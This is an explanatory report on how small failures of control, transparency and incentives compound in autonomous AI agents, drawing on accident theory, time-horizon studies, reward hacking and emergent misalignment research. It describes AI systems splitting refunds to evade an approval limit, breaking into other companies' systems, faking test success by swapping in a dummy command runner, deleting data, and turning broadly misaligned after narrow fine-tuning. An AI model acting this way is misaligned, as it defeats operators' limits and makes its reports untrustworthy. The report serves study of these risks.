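# How small failures of control, transparency or incentives can grow into large-scale AI risk when systems act autonomously

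## What does it mean for a small failure to compound?

People who study AI accidents often argue that a minor fault in an AI system, in how people monitor it, or in its makers' incentives can lead to large harm once the system acts on its own. The claim mostly concerns AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to pursue a goal, taking a series of actions without a person approving each one. The tools may be a web browser, a company's payment system or a terminal for running code. A failure compounds when it makes further failures more likely or more harmful. Many things can go wrong without compounding, and much of what looks like compounding turns out to be something else.

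### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers and pay refunds, with a rule that a manager must approve any refund above $100.

A control failure happens when the system does something its operator did not want and had tried to prevent. Here, the agent settles a $300 claim by sending three refunds of $100.

A transparency failure happens when the people responsible for a system cannot see, or do not notice, what it is doing or why. The manager's screen lists only refunds above $100, so the list stays empty and the manager assumes nothing is wrong.

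An incentive failure happens when a model, a team or a company is rewarded for something other than the intended outcome. The shop scores its agent by customer ratings, and customers who get refunds leave good ratings. If the manager's bonus depends on the same ratings, the manager has little reason to check why the list is empty.

Any of these faults would be easy to fix on its own, but they are worse together because the ratings encourage the split refunds and the screen hides them.

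### Four ways for harm to grow

Some harms add up without compounding. If the agent handles 10,000 claims a day and overpays 1% of them by $20, the shop loses $2,000 a day. With twice as many claims, it loses $4,000. The total can become large, but one mistake doesn't change the chance of another, and halving the error rate halves the loss.

Failures multiply when each one causes others. Suppose the agent keeps notes on how it settled past claims, and other agents consult those notes, so that one bad decision becomes a precedent. If 100 bad decisions lead to an average of 0.8 more each, and those lead to others at the same rate, the tenth round contains about 11. If the average is 1.2, the tenth round contains about 620. The average number of further failures that each failure causes is the growth factor. A chain dies out if the factor is below 1, but above 1 it can keep growing until someone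 stops it or there is nothing left for it to affect. Because the factor is an average, a particular chain may die out even at 1.2, for example if nobody consults the first bad note.

The growth factor matters more than the size of the initial fault. If a shop cuts its first batch of bad decisions from 100 to 10 but leaves the growth factor at 1.2, it still has about 62 bad decisions in the tenth round and more in the eleventh.

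Other failures do harm only when they coincide, though none has to cause the next. Three independent checks that each miss 5% of bad refunds will all miss the same one about once in 8,000 times. If a shared fault, such as a corrupted customer database, also makes all three checks fail together 1% of the time, they will all miss about one bad refund in 100, some eighty times as many. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards at once for the same reason a common-cause failure. Assuming that the checks are independent leads people to underestimate this risk.

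Last, a slow change can cross a threshold. Suppose the shop's staff can review 500 doubtful claims a day, and the agent refers 400 a day to them, rising 5% a month. For four months the staff can review every claim. In the fifth month referrals pass 510 a day, and from then on at least ten claims a day go unread. That month's increase was barely larger than the one before, so nobody would have identified it in advance as dangerous.

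Strictly speaking, failures compound only when they multiply, but the other patterns can start this process. For example, claims that nobody reads can become precedents. The patterns also need different remedies. If failures only add up, making fewer errors will solve the problem. If they multiply, the solution is to break the links between one failure and the next, and if they coincide, the safeguards need to differ from each other.

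### What autonomy changes

A person who approves every step stops most errors before the agent can build on them. Suppose one action in 1,000 is faulty. A reviewer who checks the work every ten actions will find a fault in roughly one batch in a hundred, and will have at most nine later actions to undo. If the reviewer waits until the agent has taken 2,000 actions, they should expect two faults, along with any later work that depends on them.

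Speed makes the same gap worse. Detection lag is the time between the start of a failure and its discovery by someone who can stop it. An agent that acts once a second takes 1,800 actions during a half-hour lag. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. The article gives no measurements to support the practitioners' warning.

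An agent's permissions also affect how far a mistake can spread. The traditional response to a compromised computer is to disconnect it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, on the same workshop, reports that isolating one machine may not stop an agent, because agents can reach many tools and connected services. An agent that can only draft replies has few ways to pass on a mistake. If it can also access the payment system and the customer database and instruct other agents, each mistake can spread in more ways, so the growth factor can rise without any change in the model.

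Running many copies of one model raises a different problem, because every copy has the same weaknesses, whereas 500 clerks would each have their own habits. If one copy checks another's work, the two may share a blind spot, which makes them more likely to miss the same error than two independent checkers would be. Incidents are also hard to reproduce and diagnose because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, a point also raised at the workshop. Copies do have an advantage over clerks in that a single repair reaches all of them.

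None of this by itself puts the growth factor above 1. An agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems, can make thousands of errors and damage only its own work, as long as the isolation works.

### Normal accidents

The general argument is older than AI agents. Its best-known form comes from the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a position paper in 1979 on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He expanded the idea into the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). A *Book Review* written for an Ohio University course describes the accident step by step.

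The Three Mile Island accident began on 28 March 1979 with perhaps a cup of water that leaked from seals in a system for purifying coolant. The leak probably caused a false signal that stopped two pumps, and the reactor lost its normal way of shedding heat. Emergency pumps started, but valves that someone had closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked their water. Two lights on the control panel might have alerted the operators, but a repair tag hung over one of them. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to lower it and then stuck open. The panel light for that valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed, and the operators had no reason to doubt that it had. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant.

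All four failures (the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light) happened within the first thirteen seconds. Judging by a gauge, the operators then thought a surge tank was about to fill, so they cut back the emergency water, as standard procedure required. This was reasonable given what they could see, but it deprived the core of water.

Perrow drew two properties from this, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity when separate failures can interact in ways nobody expected, sometimes disabling a backup that was supposed to be independent. Its parts are tightly coupled when they affect each other so directly and quickly that there is little time to step in between one failure and the next. In a system with both properties, an unexpected combination of failures can spread before anyone understands it, and Perrow argued that some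 accidents are unavoidable. "Normal" in his title means that such accidents are built into the system, not that they are frequent.

The two properties also place conflicting demands on an organisation. Operators on the spot need to use their own judgement to handle unexpected interactions, but tight coupling requires central control, since one operator's move immediately changes another's problem. Perrow thought no organisation could fully satisfy both demands. His preferred remedy was modular design, in which a failure in one unit cannot cascade into the rest. He thought people should abandon any system that could not be split up and could kill on a large scale, including existing nuclear plants.

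In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defined a normal accident as one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe" and two or more failures interact anyway, though writers on risk sometimes stretch the theory to cover any large accident. He therefore excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima. Fukushima's operator eventually admitted that it had chosen to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He treated the 2008 financial crisis in much the same way. Tight coupling let the failures cascade, but warnings had circulated for years, and firms were making too much money to heed them. In this report's terms, those were incentive failures that coupling enlarged. The difference matters for AI because an accident that follows from ignored warnings is avoidable in a way that a normal accident, if Perrow is right, is not.

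### Layers with holes, and organisations that rarely fail

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, compared defences against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese, an image that has become more familiar than Perrow's theory. The holes open, close and move, and harm gets through only when holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason attributed the holes to active failures, which people commit on the spot, and latent conditions, which may go unnoticed for a long time. The closed valves at Three Mile Island had been a latent condition for two days before the accident.

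This is the coincidence pattern, and it explains why most single faults do no damage. It is less good at showing how one failure can cause another. At Three Mile Island, the misleading light led the operators to weaken a defence that was working, and a model that treats defences as separate slices does not easily represent that.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied to Perrow's pessimism. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US aircraft carriers, where frequent disasters would be expected but did not happen. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) wrote in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that, of these activities, flight operations at sea ran under the most extreme conditions and had the greatest tension between safety and efficiency. Roberts later proposed calling an organisation "high-reliability"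 if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

Karl Weick and his colleagues tried to identify what high-reliability organisations do differently. Their staff treat a small anomaly as a symptom of something wrong in the system and report it promptly. They distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely and prepare to recover from errors as well as to prevent them. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. This offers an answer to Perrow's dilemma, because the organisation runs by hierarchy on ordinary days and loosens it when something surprising happens. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) describes the modest aim of finding and changing the organisational and regulatory faults that make accidents more likely or more severe.

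Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard case for Perrow's view because no weapon had detonated by accident, but Sagan found previously unknown near-accidents. The abstract for his talk *Limits of safety* gives three reasons to doubt that good organisation is enough. Extra safety devices often create hidden common-cause failures, one failure quickly leads to others in a tightly coupled organisation, and members with their own narrow interests learn too little from close calls.

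The evidence does not settle the matter, because Perrow's followers take a near-accident to show how close the system came to an accident, while the Berkeley school takes it to show that the last defence held. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, since it allows that normal accidents may be very rare and is therefore compatible with decades of safety. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. For AI agents, the main problem with the optimistic view is probably that Roberts's own test requires a long record of occasions on which a system could have failed badly and did not. Developers tend to replace a model well before it has accumulated such a record.

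### Control incidents and near misses

The event at the centre of this section had no official name until 16 October 2026, when NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named it in a set of voluntary practices for developers. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI, because of the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order covers what federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, so the term does not imply superhuman ability.

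NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task, or the measures that ensure human oversight. The incident need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the organisation. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised control of physical machinery. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Both occur when an agent breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

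"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a customer hides a command in an email and the shop's agent obeys it and pays out, the agencies count the payment as instructed. The definition therefore excludes it, even though it is a control failure from the shop's point of view. An executive at the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He has a commercial interest in a broader definition, but his objection is fair if the goal is to count harm. The exclusion is useful for measuring how often agents exceed their limits without an attacker's help.

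In the same document, a near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The shop's faulty screen could qualify before the agent had split any refunds, if someone noticed that the screen didn't show split refunds. Near misses matter for estimating the growth factor because the average includes chains that end early. A register of only full incidents will make failures look more prone to grow than they are.

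## Do an AI agent's errors add up over a long task?

### Independent steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), if the steps are independent and a single error ruins the task. At 1,000 steps, its chance is about 1 in 23,000. In 2023, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in a similar way that language models can't stay correct for long because they produce text one piece at a time.

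*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) starts from the same assumptions and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, therefore gives the agent an even chance of finishing a task about ten times as long.

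The pessimistic argument also leaves out recovery. If the agent catches and undoes nine errors in ten, perhaps by running tests on its own code, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps without one rises to about 90%. At 1,000 steps, that chance is back to 37%. Any fixed rate of lasting errors will make failure likely on a long enough task, but better checking can keep increasing the length at which that happens. The claim that long tasks must fail is therefore true only if the rate of lasting errors falls more slowly than tasks lengthen.

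In this arithmetic one error never changes the chance of another. The errors accumulate, but they don't compound.

### When one mistake makes the next more likely

The best-known theory of how errors compound within a task concerns machines that learn by copying an expert. For example, a self-driving car might learn from recordings of a good driver who never strays onto the verge, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back from it. A small slip then takes the car somewhere its training didn't cover, where it is more likely to slip again.

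Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much this could lower a learner's score. Suppose a task has H steps, each worth at most one point, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their bound on the points lost, up to a constant, as the smaller of H and εH². H is squared because the learner has H chances to make a first mistake, and in the worst case that mistake spoils all the remaining steps, which may number nearly H. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a learner that recovers at once loses an average of 0.1 points over 100 steps, while the bound for one that can't recover is 10. Over 1,000 steps, the first loses an average of one point, and the bound for the second is 1,000, which is every point available.

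This is a worst-case limit, and many learners will do better. Ross and Bagnell also showed that no tighter limit holds for plain copying, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). The usual remedy is to change the training. In a method called DAgger, the learner acts for itself, an expert labels the right action in the situations it reaches, and the learner trains on those labels too. This makes the error grow in proportion to task length instead of its square, according to *RLIF* (2023). However, the remedy depends on the learner being able to recover from its mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that an expert on call does not help in the worst case, an environment built so that a learner in an unfamiliar situation must keep losing.

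Language models are first trained to imitate human text, so they might have the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs almost no intelligence. Each model got a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model tested, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, and its accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on.

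To test whether the decline came simply from the growing length of the text, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models became. Larger models performed well with a long record when it was correct, but even models with more than 200 billion parameters got worse when it contained mistakes. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. The errors compound in the strict sense, because one error raises the chance of the next.

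The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success, whereas the original training rewards a plausible continuation, and the most plausible continuation of a string of errors is another error. Another is that these models worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, because the checking used up space and introduced new errors. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better, but it only suits tasks in which the older turns don't matter.

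OpenAI's GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4, could add up 432. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one lasting error in 9,750 additions.

Adding numbers is much simpler than running a company's software, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for real work. They also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests. They estimate that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of household tasks). These estimates are rough, since the researchers looked for repeated mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it can't find a better option.

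### Evidence from time horizons

If errors compound in realistic work, success should fall off unusually fast as tasks get longer. The largest body of data on this comes from METR, a research nonprofit. METR gives agents software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and estimates how agents' success rates fall as the time those people need rises. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

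In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This would happen if each task were a chain of subtasks that the agent had to get right, and if it seldom recovered from a mistake.

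If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The fit is much worse for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Given how well Claude Opus 4.5 did on long tasks, it failed short ones far more often than a constant rate would allow.

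Ord has since abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, in which the chance of surviving a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^k). The failure rate is constant if k equals 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. In Hamilton's fit, k was below 1 for every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord put the typical value of k at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people, and accepted that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed, which would be the opposite of compounding.

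Another explanation, which Ord had raised in a footnote to his first paper, is that some tasks are harder for the agent than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes. Its overall success rate is 74% on ten-minute tasks and 47% on one-hour tasks, but still 44% on two-hour tasks. The failure rate is constant for each kind of task, but overall it seems to fall steeply because almost all the successes beyond an hour come from the easy half. METR's data contain differences of this sort. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

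Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't show whether the failure rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises, because all three can produce the same falling curve. Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving every task of a given length, two attempts at a task will both succeed 25% of the time, but if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Much of the apparent fall in the failure rate may therefore come from mixing tasks the agent can do with tasks it can't.

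Using the repeated attempts, Zhao found no good evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For five leading models on the original tasks, the data suggested a rising rate. Compounding errors would produce that, but so would tasks whose difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time they take people. The finding is also fragile, because it relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data and, on METR's newer set of tasks, it disappears when Zhao keeps only those for which METR had timed people's attempts. Zhao is the paper's only author and checked proofs that AI assistants had largely derived. The paper's safer conclusion is that the shape of METR's curve can't show whether agents' errors compound.

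METR's more recent estimates are even harder to interpret because the tasks are now almost too easy to measure the models' abilities. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgement. When asked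 to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

The human completion times are uncertain too. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in these times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, though the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty for AI models barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

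For anyone worried about small failures, the most serious gap is the lack of measurements at high reliability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and can't be used to judge dependable performance. He is right that a company wouldn't trust an agent that fails half the time with its payments. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extrapolating from the existing data isn't a reliable alternative, since Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

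### Drift and noise

How far errors accumulate also depends on their direction. If each of 100 steps is off by 0.1 in the same direction, the final result is off by 10. If the direction is random, most of the errors cancel and the typical final error is 0.1 × √100, or 1. Over 10,000 steps, the steady error reaches 1,000, while the random error is typically 10, because steady error grows in proportion to the number of steps and random error grows with the square root of that number. The shop's refund agent would make steady errors if it always rounded in the customer's favour, and random ones if it misread figures at random.

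*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines which kind of error dominates as models reason for longer. The researchers gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes between attempts. Suppose an agent's answers are on average 3 units too high and typically scatter by 4 units around that average. Its mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, and variance makes up 16 of that, or 64%. The researchers call this share "error-incoherence". A score of 0 means that the model always makes the same mistake, and a score of 1 means that its mistakes follow no pattern.

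The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained the result, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were clearly more incoherent than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

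The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, their incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

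Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, long tasks are less dangerous than the drift arithmetic implies, and some of the remedies are simple. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts. It did not reduce the bias, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the answers share.

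There are reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. Incoherence is a share of the total error, so it can rise while the total falls, and a more incoherent model may still be the safer one. The tests also had clear right answers, which left little room for a gap between what the developers rewarded and what they wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that where such a gap exists, which is the case that matters most for incentive failures, the bias it causes would come to dominate the error as models improve.

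Another problem is that the study compares separate attempts, whereas the drift arithmetic concerns steps within one attempt. An agent might behave well in 29 attempts out of 30 and work methodically towards something harmful in the other. That attempt would count as variance because the others don't repeat it, even though the agent pursued a consistent aim throughout it. A high incoherence score is therefore little help in predicting whether a particular failure will come to nothing or be carried through.

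### Failing a task and causing damage

All these measurements count an attempt as a failure if it doesn't produce the required result, but most failed attempts are harmless. An agent that can't fix a bug, for example, wastes some computing time. An agent can also do damage while succeeding. If it fixes the bug but also deletes a folder it wrongly took to be unused, a test that checks only the bug would count the attempt as a success. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR acknowledging that very few of its tasks are "punishing", meaning that a single mistake seldom has serious consequences, so the tasks show little of this kind of damage.

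Irreversible errors add up over a long task because the agent can't undo them, however quickly it notices them. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently deleting the wrong records, the chance of at least one such deletion is about 1% over 100 steps and 63% over 10,000. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging over several attempts is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the world usually can't be reset between attempts.

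More reliable agents don't necessarily do less damage. If a new model makes half as many destructive errors per step, but its owner gives it ten times as much work, the number of destructive errors rises fivefold. Coding agents have already deleted company data, and as agents become able to complete longer tasks, companies have a reason to leave them unsupervised for longer.

The damage from an error depends heavily on the agent's permissions, which its error rate and time horizon don't measure. An agent that can delete a shop's customer database may erase years of records with one mistaken command. With read-only access, the same command would produce an error message, and the agent would fail only that step.

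## How can a slightly wrong reward produce broad misbehaviour?

### Reward hacking

An agent sometimes does harm because its training rewarded the harmful behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers want this score, called the reward, to measure success, but it can only measure what they specified. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

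Many examples come from programming, where the reward usually depends on whether the model's code passes a set of tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that were supposed to fix a bug but instead downloaded a file that already contained the fix. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b programming tasks with tests that it couldn't overwrite. The model replaced the program that ran commands on the computer with a dummy that always reported success.

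Cheating of this kind can compound during training, because each success makes further cheating more likely. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds of cheating. It will cheat on more than half its attempts after seven rounds and on over 99% after fourteen. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, saw a similar rise when they trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions failed. By the end of training, after only 24 steps, the models that learned to cheat did so on nearly every attempt.

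### When the reward leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several things and a machine whose reward counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one thing eventually means accepting less of another. They prove that, under certain conditions, a machine that keeps increasing the reward will eventually leave the person worse off than at the start, with no limit to how much worse.

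Suppose a shop's agent has 100 hours of computing time a day, which it can spend on replying quickly or on checking its replies. If it spends *a* hours on speed and *b* hours on checking, the true value to the shop is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra hour on either helps less than the one before, and having almost no checking is very bad. The agent starts with 10 hours on each and 80 unused, and its reward counts only speed.

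| Hours on speed | Hours on checking | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

The incomplete reward works well while there are unused hours. After that, every extra hour for speed has to come from checking. With 90 hours on speed and 10 on checking, moving another hour to speed loses the shop about nine times as much value as it gains. At 99 and 1, the value is back to where it began, and it keeps falling without limit as checking approaches zero. The best division would have been 50 hours each, for a value of 7.8. Since the reward rises the whole time, a manager who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

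Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only two of these. Whichever two they choose, the total value eventually falls below its starting point.

The proof assumes that the reward always rises with the things it counts and omits at least one thing the person values. It also assumes that everything valued competes for the same limited resources, that a large enough loss of one thing outweighs any possible gain in the others, and that the omitted thing can fall that far. Finally, it assumes that the machine pursues the same reward indefinitely.

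Some of these assumptions often fail in practice. If the shop's software reserves five hours a day for checking, the agent stops at 95 and 5, where the value is 6.2, well above the starting point. The shop ends up worse off only if checking can fall below about one hour. Valued things also don't always compete, since a more skilful programmer may write code that is both faster and clearer. And real training stops after a finite number of steps. Limiting how hard a machine optimises is a recognised way to reduce the risk, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among the works that discuss it. The theorem shows the direction in which strong optimisation pushes, but it doesn't show how close any particular system is to the point where the value starts to fall.

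A reward can also go wrong when it omits nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a reward can cause severe misalignment if it gives even slight credit for a step towards the goal as well as for the goal itself. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 points for finishing a project and 50 for each day it spends at the halfway stage. If every project takes 100 days, including a long wait before the next one can start, the points for finishing average 10 a day. The agent can earn more by staying at the halfway stage forever, which gives it 50 a day.

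### Correcting the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied what happens if the person can change the reward at regular intervals. At each review, the person rewards whatever would then do the most good for the resources it uses. When the shop's agent reaches a division of 90 and 10 hours, the person rewards checking. If the agent moves five hours to checking between reviews, it reaches the best division after eight reviews.

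This works only if reviews are frequent relative to how fast the agent moves hours. If the agent could move 89 hours before the next review, the same correction would take the split from 90 and 10 to 1 and 99, and the value would be back at 4.6. Detection lag therefore matters even when the person knows the right correction.

The proof also assumes that the agent wastes nothing. Without that assumption, the agent might destroy a lot of something valuable for a tiny gain in reward, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The person must also be able to see what has become scarce, and the agent must not obstruct the change.

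Another remedy is to stop the agent from affecting anything the reward omits. The shop's agent would then use the spare hours and stop at 90 and 10. This is difficult in practice because people value many things they forgot to mention, and these are mostly unknown. If the person could combine this restriction with regular correction, the agent would approach the best possible state.

Developers correct rewards during training, sometimes on a large scale. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a system trained by reinforcement learning, records 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during a single run. Some tasks leaked the names of hidden tests, and others included the correct repair in the project's history. The developers had audited the tasks beforehand, but they considered training the real test of the tasks because the system became better at finding flaws. Xiaomi's developers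 used a separate agent to look for exploits, fixed what it found and repeated the search until it found no more. A more capable model might still find exploits that the agent missed.

### How a narrow fault can spread within a model

A flawed reward for programming is a bigger problem if it also affects a model's behaviour outside programming. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training on a narrow fault could have such wide effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without a warning. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

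*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Apparently, a model trained on the same insecure code didn't either when the users in the training examples asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, so the insecure code alone didn't explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggested that the context mattered because giving someone insecure code without a warning implies bad intentions, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not.

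Other researchers have since found the effect in several families of models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that narrow sets of bad medical, financial and sporting advice produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), it appeared even in models with 0.5 billion parameters. OpenAI produced it in its reasoning model o3-mini by using reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers in one narrow subject. The effect was stronger in a version that had not learned to refuse harmful requests.

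However, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehaviour varied between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would produce it. This suggests that the narrow training draws on associations the model already has.

Training on good examples can hide the problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as Python code. With the same instruction, GPT-4.1's rate rose from below 2.1% to 31.2%.

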